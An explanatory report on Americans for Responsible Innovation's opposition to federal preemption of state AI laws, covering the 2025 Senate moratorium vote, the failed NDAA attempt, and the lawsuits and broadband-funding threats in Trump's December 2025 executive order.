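# Americans for Responsible Innovation's opposition to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

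## Who ARI is and how the fight over state AI laws began

Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directs the Justice Department to sue states over their artificial intelligence (AI) laws. It also threatens to withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration finds too burdensome. Trump wants companies to have "a central source of approval" instead of separate ones in California, New York and elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, opposes the order. Its president, Brad Carson, says the order will "hit a brick wall in the courts", according to *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* by Chris MacKenzie, the group's communications chief.

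### The organization and its money

Carson founded ARI in late 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely and need not publish its donors. Carson represented Oklahoma in Congress as a Democrat and later served as Under Secretary of the Army and as president of the University of Tulsa. Gastfriend, the executive director, used to run a digital health startup. The group's main link to Congress is Doug Calidas, who was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin, according to ARI's *Team*. He leads ARI's policy development and outreach to policymakers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Doug Calidas*.

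When ARI launched, Carson and Gastfriend wrote in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* that it was funded by individuals "rather than by industry". Its listed supporters now also include foundations (the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving), and its individual donors include the two founders. ARI takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-U.S. entities and says it is "run fully independently of our donors". Coefficient Giving is a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a recommended grant of $3 million over two years.

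Critics of AI safety groups have focused on money from such sources. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained in 2025 of "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) traced most of it to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that includes many people worried about catastrophe from AI, and counted Open Philanthropy among the organizations aligned with it. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) made a more detailed charge, describing coordinated lobbying for AI laws in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. It names Encode AI and the Secure AI Project but not ARI, which is linked to them only through donors. Encode's founder has said that Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies were her main funders, and the Secure AI Project's leader spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. A shared funder is weak evidence about who decides ARI's positions. ARI's general response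 on the subject is that it is independent.

Carson also co-founded Public First Action, a separate nonprofit that spends on elections, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 and works with three political action committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one bipartisan, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave $20 million of that. In April, Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group's main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors lighter regulation and had raised more than $75 million by June, WYSU (2026) reported.

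Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that it is awkward to campaign for transparency in AI through a group that can keep its donors secret. None of this shows that Anthropic funds ARI. But the man who speaks for ARI against the order also helps run an election fund that got about a quarter of its money from Anthropic. Anthropic described the fund as opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards, which is very close to ARI's own position.

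### Why states were writing AI laws

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It normally requires an act of Congress or an agency rule made under one. An executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws", Pat Garofalo said in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025). This is why the order relies on lawsuits and funding, and why supporters of preemption had gone to Congress first.

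Congress had left AI regulation open to the states. A bipartisan Senate working group published an AI roadmap in 2024, but it led to no legislation, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. By May 2025, legislators in at least 45 states had introduced about 550 AI bills that year, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (2025). In June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and allied business groups put the figure at more than 1,000, including local bills. State legislators saw the number as proof that states were doing the work of regulating AI, while the business groups saw a "growing patchwork," though many of the bills were never going to pass.

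The laws that did pass vary widely. Colorado's AI Act, enacted in May 2024, required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems, which influence decisions such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. They also had to assess the impact of their systems and keep a risk management policy. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act, of June 2024, restricts the algorithmic feeds and nighttime notifications that social media platforms may send to minors without a parent's consent. California's SB 53, from the fall of 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) mentions it among significant AI rules.

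### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a moratorium that would bar states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that ease the adoption of AI, laws of general application and criminal penalties. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, admitted afterwards that she had missed the section and would have voted no if she had known about it, StateScoop reported.

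Supporters of the moratorium cited the cost of complying with many rules at once and competition with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The business groups added that companies want to sell one national product, so the strictest states would in effect set the rules for states that had chosen not to regulate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, presented the moratorium as a stopgap while Congress wrote something better.

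The budget bill was moving through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps mainly non-budgetary provisions out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* explains. A state would have to pause its AI rules to qualify for money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for building internet access. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the revised version.

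Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition covered only a new appropriation of $500 million. It covered the full $42 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), a statement from the opposing side. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Commerce Department could take back money it had already committed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. Under Cruz's reading, a large state could keep its AI laws by giving up a modest sum, while hardly any state could afford to keep them under Cantwell's.

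### ARI's report and campaign

ARI published its analysis on June 6, the day after the Senate text appeared. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) sorted 16 enacted state laws into five policy areas and rated each law as likely, possibly or unlikely to be void under the moratorium. His ratings are listed below.

| Policy area | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and algorithmic interaction | 2 | 1 | 0 |
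| Government use of AI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Children's online safety | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transparency and accountability of developers and deployers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms from generative AI | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All 16 laws | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Colorado's act was an easy case because it creates civil liability for developers of AI systems. Two laws in California and New Hampshire on state agencies' use of AI looked safe because they do not seem to affect interstate commerce.

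New York's law on children's social media feeds shows how the harder ratings worked. The moratorium defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues an output such as "a score, classification, or recommendation" to materially influence or replace human decisions. The feeds New York restricts rank posts by predicting what will hold the user's attention, which looks like a recommendation. On a plain reading, the moratorium would therefore stop the state from enforcing its law. Haykel rated this result only "possible" because nobody seems to have intended it. A judge might also doubt that choosing the next video "replaces" anyone's decision.

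Haykel concluded that the moratorium would reach well beyond what most people understand as AI, into social media and data privacy, and would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. The claim about its reach is better supported, because it follows from the moratorium's definitions. The ratings are one analyst's reading of a text that no court ever interpreted. ARI also didn't explain how it chose the sample of laws, and half of them fall in the middle category. The analysis treats the House ban and the Senate's funding condition as having similar effects, but whether they would depends on how much money a state stood to lose.

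In the paper, Haykel was more open to preemption than ARI's campaign might suggest. He granted that a single federal rule could spare startups high compliance costs and help American firms compete abroad, but he objected to removing state laws with nothing to replace them. Carson took the same position in June. In *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie quoted him as seeing "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework.

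The campaign mostly aimed to show how broad the opposition was. ARI helped organize a letter from 260 state legislators (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) from all 50 states. It also helped assemble a second coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and hosted a press conference with Republican state lawmakers. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, defended his state's approach, which includes a regulatory "sandbox" where companies can test new technology, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025). With Accountable Tech and Public Citizen, ARI also gathered more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks.

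To show that the public agreed, MacKenzie cited two surveys in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. In one, by the children's advocacy group Common Sense, 81 percent of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", though that wording made a high figure likely. The more useful survey, by Pew, found that three times as many adults worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI as worried that it would do too much.

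### The 99-1 vote

Days before the Senate voted, Cruz struck a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared the moratorium threatened her state's ELVIS Act, a law against AI imitations of artists' voices. The deal would shorten the moratorium to five years and still let states protect children and artists as long as their laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the compromise was "much-needed". ARI's coalition argued that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design, so the exemption would not protect the laws it listed.

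Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025.

The tally does not show how many senators opposed the moratorium, because Cruz had already lost and its supporters had nothing left to defend. He suggested a voice vote, which would have recorded no names, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Cruz then voted to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator to vote no, opposed the broader budget bill. Cruz insisted that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who welcomed the result, said the moratorium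 had looked likely to survive only hours before.

The Senate rejected a long freeze on state AI laws with no federal rules behind it, not preemption itself. Blackburn objected that Congress had not yet passed "federally preemptive legislation" to protect children online. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work on a federal framework. The Republican majority had little room for dissent, as the budget bill itself passed 51-50 with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had come out against the moratorium. ARI was one organizer among many, and nothing in the record separates the effect of its letters from that of the governors.

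MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* quoted Carson as calling a freeze on state laws without a serious replacement "a political nonstarter". When a draft of Trump's order leaked in November, MacKenzie's *Trump Admin Leaks Draft AI Law Preemption Exec Order* quoted him as saying that Congress had "explicitly rejected" preemption tied to broadband funding. That fairly describes what the Senate struck, though the House had passed its own moratorium in May before accepting the bill without one. After the Senate vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption, and by November Republican leaders were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill.

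## The attempt to block state AI laws through the defense bill

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders wanted to use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill, to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump backed the idea on Truth Social the next evening, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Scalise and Sacks were already leading a private effort to win over lawmakers, mainly to head off new rules in New York and California. They seemed to have little time, because Congress planned to finish the bill that week.

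On December 2, Scalise gave up on adding the proposal to the defense bill. He told reporters that the NDAA "wasn't the best place for this to fit" but that leaders were "still looking at other places", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Nobody had published the proposal by then, and the bill became law later that month without it.

### Why Republican leaders chose the defense bill

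Preemption was unlikely to pass as a separate bill. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and preemption seemed unable to get them with Blackburn and another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, opposed, according to Reason. The NDAA passes almost every year. If leaders wrote preemption into the final version, members who disliked it could stop it only by voting against a bill that governs nearly $1 trillion of defense spending. The NDAA is also exempt from the Byrd Rule, so supporters of preemption did not have to recast the ban as a condition on broadband money, as Cruz had done in June.

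Lawmakers often add unrelated measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has come through the NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The fiscal 2026 act alone contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

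But opponents of a measure can also threaten to vote against the must-pass bill that contains it. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, urged their Democratic colleagues to oppose the whole NDAA if it included a moratorium, telling them that Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the measure "a poison pill". In the House, a supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose any such language. Adding preemption could therefore lose the defense bill votes, which gave the chairs of the Armed Services committees a reason to keep it out, whatever they thought of state AI laws.

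### ARI's objection to the process

ARI responded within days. Its first statement, MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, pointed out that neither the House nor the Senate had included preemption in the version of the NDAA it passed, and that Scalise had not released the measure's text or an outline of its scope and duration. Gastfriend called this "the worst kind of backroom politics" and said that congressional leaders should have learned from their defeat in the summer.

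The complaints about lateness and secrecy were justified. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that the measure's precise language was still unknown two weeks later, on the day Scalise dropped it. No committee had debated the measure, and states could not check which of their laws were at risk.

The complaint that Congress had already rejected the idea is weaker, because some of the November drafts reportedly included federal rules and the freeze it rejected in the summer did not.

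The fact that the measure was an add-on is also fairly weak grounds for opposing it, because Congress has long used the NDAA for larger purposes. The Nunn-Lugar program, one of the most successful efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, began as a proposed NDAA amendment, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology objected more narrowly that preemption had nothing to do with defense. That does distinguish it from most of the AI provisions that became law, which tell the Defense Department how to test, buy and secure its own systems. But an argument about procedure alone would apply equally to an AI safety law added at the last minute, so ARI needed to show that the measure itself was bad.

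### Judging a measure nobody had seen

Gastfriend warned that a "hastily-drafted preemption measure" threatened state laws that protect young people online, shield artists from deepfakes and support workers facing automation. In the same statement, Gastfriend complained that nobody outside the negotiations knew the measure's scope. ARI therefore could not have inferred these effects from the text. It seems to have assumed that the new measure would resemble the summer's moratorium, which it called "similar" and which Haykel had analyzed for the group.

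That was a reasonable guess in mid-November, when Scalise was describing a ban on enforcement, but it became less so within days. Axios reported that by November 20 several proposals were circulating, from limited preemption to language that mirrored California's new AI law. Some would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights".

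A federal standard might not have addressed ARI's concern. One copied from California's SB 53, for example, would have set rules for the most powerful models but done nothing about deepfakes of singers or the feeds that children see. If the bill had displaced only state laws on the same subject as SB 53, most of the laws Gastfriend listed would have survived. If it had displaced all state regulation of AI, many of them would have been lost without a federal replacement. The effect depended on the wording of the preemption clause, and the public never saw one.

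ARI was less careful after the measure failed. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* says in its subtitle that the measure "would have banned state AI safeguards", and Carson spoke of "a rules-free zone for Big Tech". In November ARI had described a threat, but in December it was describing the contents of a text that was still unpublished. Hawley did the same when he said that "no regulation that touches AI" could have remained in force, according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). The measure's supporters bear much of the blame for the confusion, because they could have corrected these claims by publishing a draft.

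The more defensible version of ARI's argument is that states should keep their laws until Congress agrees on a replacement. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said on December 3 that he did not oppose preemption with a reasonable standard, but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). Carson had said much the same in June.

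### Scalise's reply

Scalise argued that leaving the states alone was the greater danger. He said "states like California" could "wreck the ability to innovate in artificial intelligence" and compared them to Europe, which he accused of overregulating, according to Werner (2025) in *Scalise Says GOP Searching for New Path to Advance AI Preemption*. Trump warned that China would "easily catch us" if companies had to follow 50 sets of rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said preemption would lower what governments pay for technology now and raise growth and federal revenue later, S&P Global (2025) reported.

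In a November 21 letter to congressional leaders, California's Attorney General (2025) noted that the state passed the country's first comprehensive privacy law and is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. This is good evidence that a state can regulate technology without driving the industry away. It is weaker evidence about AI laws specifically, since Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 only two months earlier and nobody could yet measure its effects.

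House Democrats pointed to the companies' own reactions to SB 53. According to a letter from Rep. Matsui's office (2025), Anthropic had endorsed it, OpenAI was "pleased" with it and Meta called it "a positive step". Those reactions undercut the claim that California was wrecking innovation, at least with this law. But OpenAI had praised the law as a path toward harmony with federal rules. Both OpenAI and Meta were arguing that autumn for a federal standard that would override state ones, so accepting SB 53 didn't mean they wanted dozens of other state laws.

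### Who opposed the measure, and ARI's part

ARI helped organize the two main coalitions against the summer moratorium. In its November statement, it mentioned this but did not claim to have helped organize the new letters. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* publicized the state lawmakers' letter without saying who had organized it.

Another advocacy group produced the broadest letter, which came from more than 250 organizations, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) does not list ARI as a signer, although it lists Encode AI, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which was ARI's partner on the summer petition. ARI gave no reason for its absence, but the letter says that Americans have rejected preemption "as a concept",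 which goes further than Carson, who was willing to discuss it.

| Opponents | What they did | ARI's part |
|---|---|---|
| State lawmakers | Letter of November 24, from 43 states | Publicized it; claimed no role in organizing it |
| Advocacy groups and unions | Letter of November 19, convened by Demand Progress | Did not sign |
| State attorneys general | Letter of November 25, from 36 jurisdictions | None known |
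| House Democrats | Letter of November 26 | None known, but the letter cites the summer coalitions ARI helped organize |
| Whistleblower groups | Letter of December 2 | Cited it; did not sign |
| Faith leaders and unions | Separate letters | Cited them |

ARI said "over 290" state lawmakers signed the new letter, but its own breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280. It did not explain the difference. Signers of the June letter were split almost evenly between the parties, while the new letter had more Democrats and fewer Republicans than the earlier one. The organizers had only a week this time, which may partly explain the change.

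The attorneys general were probably harder for Republican leaders to dismiss. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included Republicans from Indiana, Kansas, South Carolina and Scalise's home state of Louisiana, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. They listed the kinds of state law they wanted to keep, such as bans on deceptive deepfakes, limits on using algorithms to set rents and requirements that companies tell customers when they are dealing with an AI. They also asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules, which was close to ARI's position.

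The whistleblower groups made an argument that ARI had not. Many states protect employees who report violations of the law, so if Congress removed state AI laws, these protections would cover fewer reports. SB 53 also protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks even when no one has broken a law. The signers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, opposed any deal that traded state laws for federal whistleblower protections, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

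ARI also directed readers to NoAILawBan.org, which kept a running list of lawmakers and "thought leaders" who had spoken out against the measure. Such a list helps reporters and congressional staff find opponents, especially Republican ones. Because it includes only opponents, it doesn't show how opinion in Congress was divided.

### Why the measure failed

Carson credited the public campaign. He said the industry's second attempt had "activated a movement that clapped back" and that Congress had "gotten the message". Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) gives this some independent support. It reported six months later that advocacy groups and state lawmakers across the country had "inundated" Republicans with objections.

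The order of events suggests the measure was in trouble before most of the campaign took place. Axios called it "a long shot" on November 21 and reported that the leaders of both Armed Services committees were wary of it. Of the letters in the table with known dates, only Demand Progress's was out by then. The whistleblowers sent theirs the day Scalise dropped the measure. On December 1, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said the proposal had not reached the party leaders' negotiations.

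Republicans were also divided. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy saw the measure as federal overreach. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders was another prominent opponent, but when Adams asked about the measure's return, her office replied only that she supported Trump's leadership on AI. Because Democrats were threatening to vote against the NDAA, Republican leaders could lose few votes from their own party. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the measure had "lost its momentum" and "doesn't have enough support."

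Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the measure's failure. Congress missed its November target and Rogers planned to release the final text on December 4, so the measure's backers had almost two weeks more than they expected. They still didn't settle on a version that both sides would accept. "Both sides are kind of dug in," Thune said on the day the measure failed.

The campaign and the Republican split are overlapping explanations, because the Republican governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers were part of both. Their opposition and the Democrats' threat most likely made the measure too risky for the people responsible for the defense bill. ARI helped build that opposition in the summer and publicized it in November, but it probably contributed only modestly to the second defeat. Demand Progress can claim at least as much credit for the organizing.

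### The fiscal 2027 bill

In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues wrote that the NDAA for fiscal 2027 "could also serve as the vehicle" for another attempt at preemption, since an election year leaves few other bills to attach it to. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

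The known fights over AI in the bill have been about issues other than preemption. Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued against using the bill to restrict exports of AI chips. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had backed the 2025 moratorium, left preemption off the list of provisions it singled out for support in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The White House had by then turned instead to negotiating with Blackburn over a package that would pair preemption with protections for children and artists.

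By early December 2026, no attempt to add preemption to the fiscal 2027 bill was publicly known. One could still emerge while the bill is pending, since the 2025 attempt became public only after both chambers had passed their versions.

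## The order's lawsuits and funding threats

A draft executive order leaked on November 19, 2025, while Scalise was still trying to attach preemption to the defense bill. Like Cruz's provision in June, it would have used broadband money to pressure states over their AI laws. Carson called the draft "obvious overreach" and said the public did not want "a wild west for Big Tech", according to MacKenzie.

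ARI said the draft order would "ban states from regulating AI", as the moratorium proposed that summer would have. The order Trump signed three weeks later does not contain such a ban or void any state law by itself. A state can keep enforcing its AI laws unless a court blocks them, a valid federal rule displaces them or the state gives in to federal pressure.

### What the order tells agencies to do

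The signed text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives agencies six enforcement tasks.

| Task | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 |
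| Make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 |
| Decide whether other discretionary grants can carry similar conditions | All agencies | None |
| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state ones | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list appears |

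The Task Force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". It does not have to wait for the Commerce Department's list.

The list matters more for the funding, because a state loses eligibility only if one of its laws is on it. The department must list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The first category matches the administration's complaint about Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order singles out. The second could include transparency laws such as California's SB 53. The order doesn't otherwise define "onerous", so the department has wide discretion.

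Non-deployment funds are the BEAD money left over once a state has covered the cost of building its networks. They come to about $20 billion of the program's $42 billion, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). ARI's December statement described the order as cutting BEAD funding for "states that have passed AI safeguards", which is too broad. The threat covers only the leftover money and only states with listed laws, and it applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The provision on other grants could reach further. A state with a disfavored law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs.

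The tasks for the two commissions come closest to preemption in the strict sense. The FTC's task rests on the idea that a state law requiring a model to change a truthful answer makes the company deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. But the FTC would issue only a policy statement, which explains how the agency reads the law and does not bind judges. The FCC would consider a rule, although Congress has never expressly given it authority over AI models. The FCC's 90-day deadline runs from the date the Commerce Department publishes its list.

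### The Commerce Clause theory

In his statement on the signed order, Carson said it relies on a "flimsy and overly broad interpretation" of the Commerce Clause that venture capitalists had "cooked up" over the previous six months, MacKenzie reported. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long read into it an unwritten limit on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars them from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has passed no law.

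Carson did not name the venture capitalists, but he most likely meant Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley firm that invests heavily in AI. In September 2025, the firm published a Commerce Clause argument about state AI laws. It accepted that states may police harmful uses of AI within their borders, but it objected to laws on how developers build and test models, because a developer usually offers the same model across the country. If one large state sets rules for that model, companies and customers everywhere bear the cost, while the benefit to the state's residents may be small or uncertain. The firm wanted legislators and courts to weigh those costs against the local benefits.

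The concern is reasonable, because people in Texas cannot vote out the California legislators whose rules shape the products they use. The question is how far the courts' existing tests address it.

Courts first check whether a state law discriminates against out-of-state companies. If it does, it is almost always invalid. If it treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike, courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. They uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This standard favors the state, since the challenger has to show that the burden far outweighs the benefits.

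*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost of compliance. The producers argued that a state law is generally invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only by five votes to four, and most of the justices kept the balancing test.

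NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that Colorado's AI Act violates the dormant Commerce Clause because it covers developers with no presence in Colorado if their systems affect a single resident. Under these tests, a discrimination claim would probably fail because the act does not favor Colorado's own developers. The act's reach beyond the state is also not enough to show a violation after the pork case, in which California regulated out-of-state producers through what they sold to Californians.

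That leaves the balancing test, under which a challenger would need solid evidence of very high costs to win. Developers would say that they can't sensibly build a separate model for Colorado, so its duty of care would affect the design of products used nationwide. Pork producers made a similar complaint about separating the meat bound for California. But much of what Colorado requires is documentation, which a company can prepare without changing its model for everyone else. The state also has a strong interest in protecting its residents from discrimination in jobs, loans and housing.

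The doctrine still has some force. In December 2023, seven months after the pork decision, a federal judge blocked a Minnesota law on drug prices. The *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2023) was based on a claim that the law directly regulated transactions wholly outside Minnesota. An AI law that tried to govern a sale between a developer in California and a customer in Texas could be challenged on the same ground. Colorado's act is safer because it concerns decisions about Colorado consumers.

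Carson was therefore right that the theory is too broad if the administration plans to use it against state AI laws in general. It is fair to call the theory "flimsy" when it is used against a law like Colorado's, but less fair when the law reaches transactions with no local customer. "Cooked up" is unfair to the firm, which applied a doctrine much older than the firm to a new product. Carson also overstated how much the order depends on the theory, since interstate commerce is only one of the grounds the order gives the Task Force.

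His complaint that the order attacks state safeguards "without any replacement at the federal level" is accurate. The order calls for legislation and for the FCC to consider a disclosure standard, but it imposes no rules on AI companies in the meantime.

ARI scheduled a virtual press conference for December 15 on the order's legal basis, with Calidas as moderator. According to MacKenzie's *Press Conference*, the panelists were outside experts Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, Slade Bond of the law firm Cuneo Gilbert & LaDuca, and Jamie Susskind of ACG Advocacy. Other opponents, including the American Economic Liberties Project, had reached similar conclusions about the limits of an executive order.

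### Who can put conditions on broadband money

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, but the conditions must be clear enough that a state knows what it is agreeing to, and they must relate to the purpose of the grant. An agency can add conditions only if Congress has authorized it to. The dispute over BEAD is therefore mostly about what the 2021 infrastructure law, which created the program, allows the Commerce Department to require.

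Doris Matsui, the California Democrat who co-sponsors a bill to repeal the order, said at a House hearing in June 2026 that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", Roll Call reported. The administration's best reply is that the law leaves the department some discretion over how states use leftover money. The order also requires the department to explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens BEAD's networks and the AI services that run on them. That explanation would help answer the objection that AI laws have nothing to do with broadband, but the argument is weak because a rule on AI in hiring does not make it harder to lay fiber.

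ARI argued that Congress had rejected this very link in the 99-1 vote. That argument is legally weaker than it might seem, because a rejected proposal does not change existing law and senators may vote against a measure for many reasons. But the vote does weaken any claim that Congress has quietly approved the condition, and courts give a president less room to act against the will of Congress than with its support. Cruz's attempt to write the condition into a statute also suggests that the department lacks the authority to impose it, since he would otherwise have had less reason to try. Matsui's argument about existing law is stronger in court, and the vote ARI cites supports it.

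### The Colorado case

The administration first went to court by joining a case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI Act before it took effect on June 30. The company argued that the act compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, burdens interstate commerce, is too vague, and violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues' *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that the Commerce Clause claim used both the argument about control beyond the state's borders and the *Pike* balancing test.

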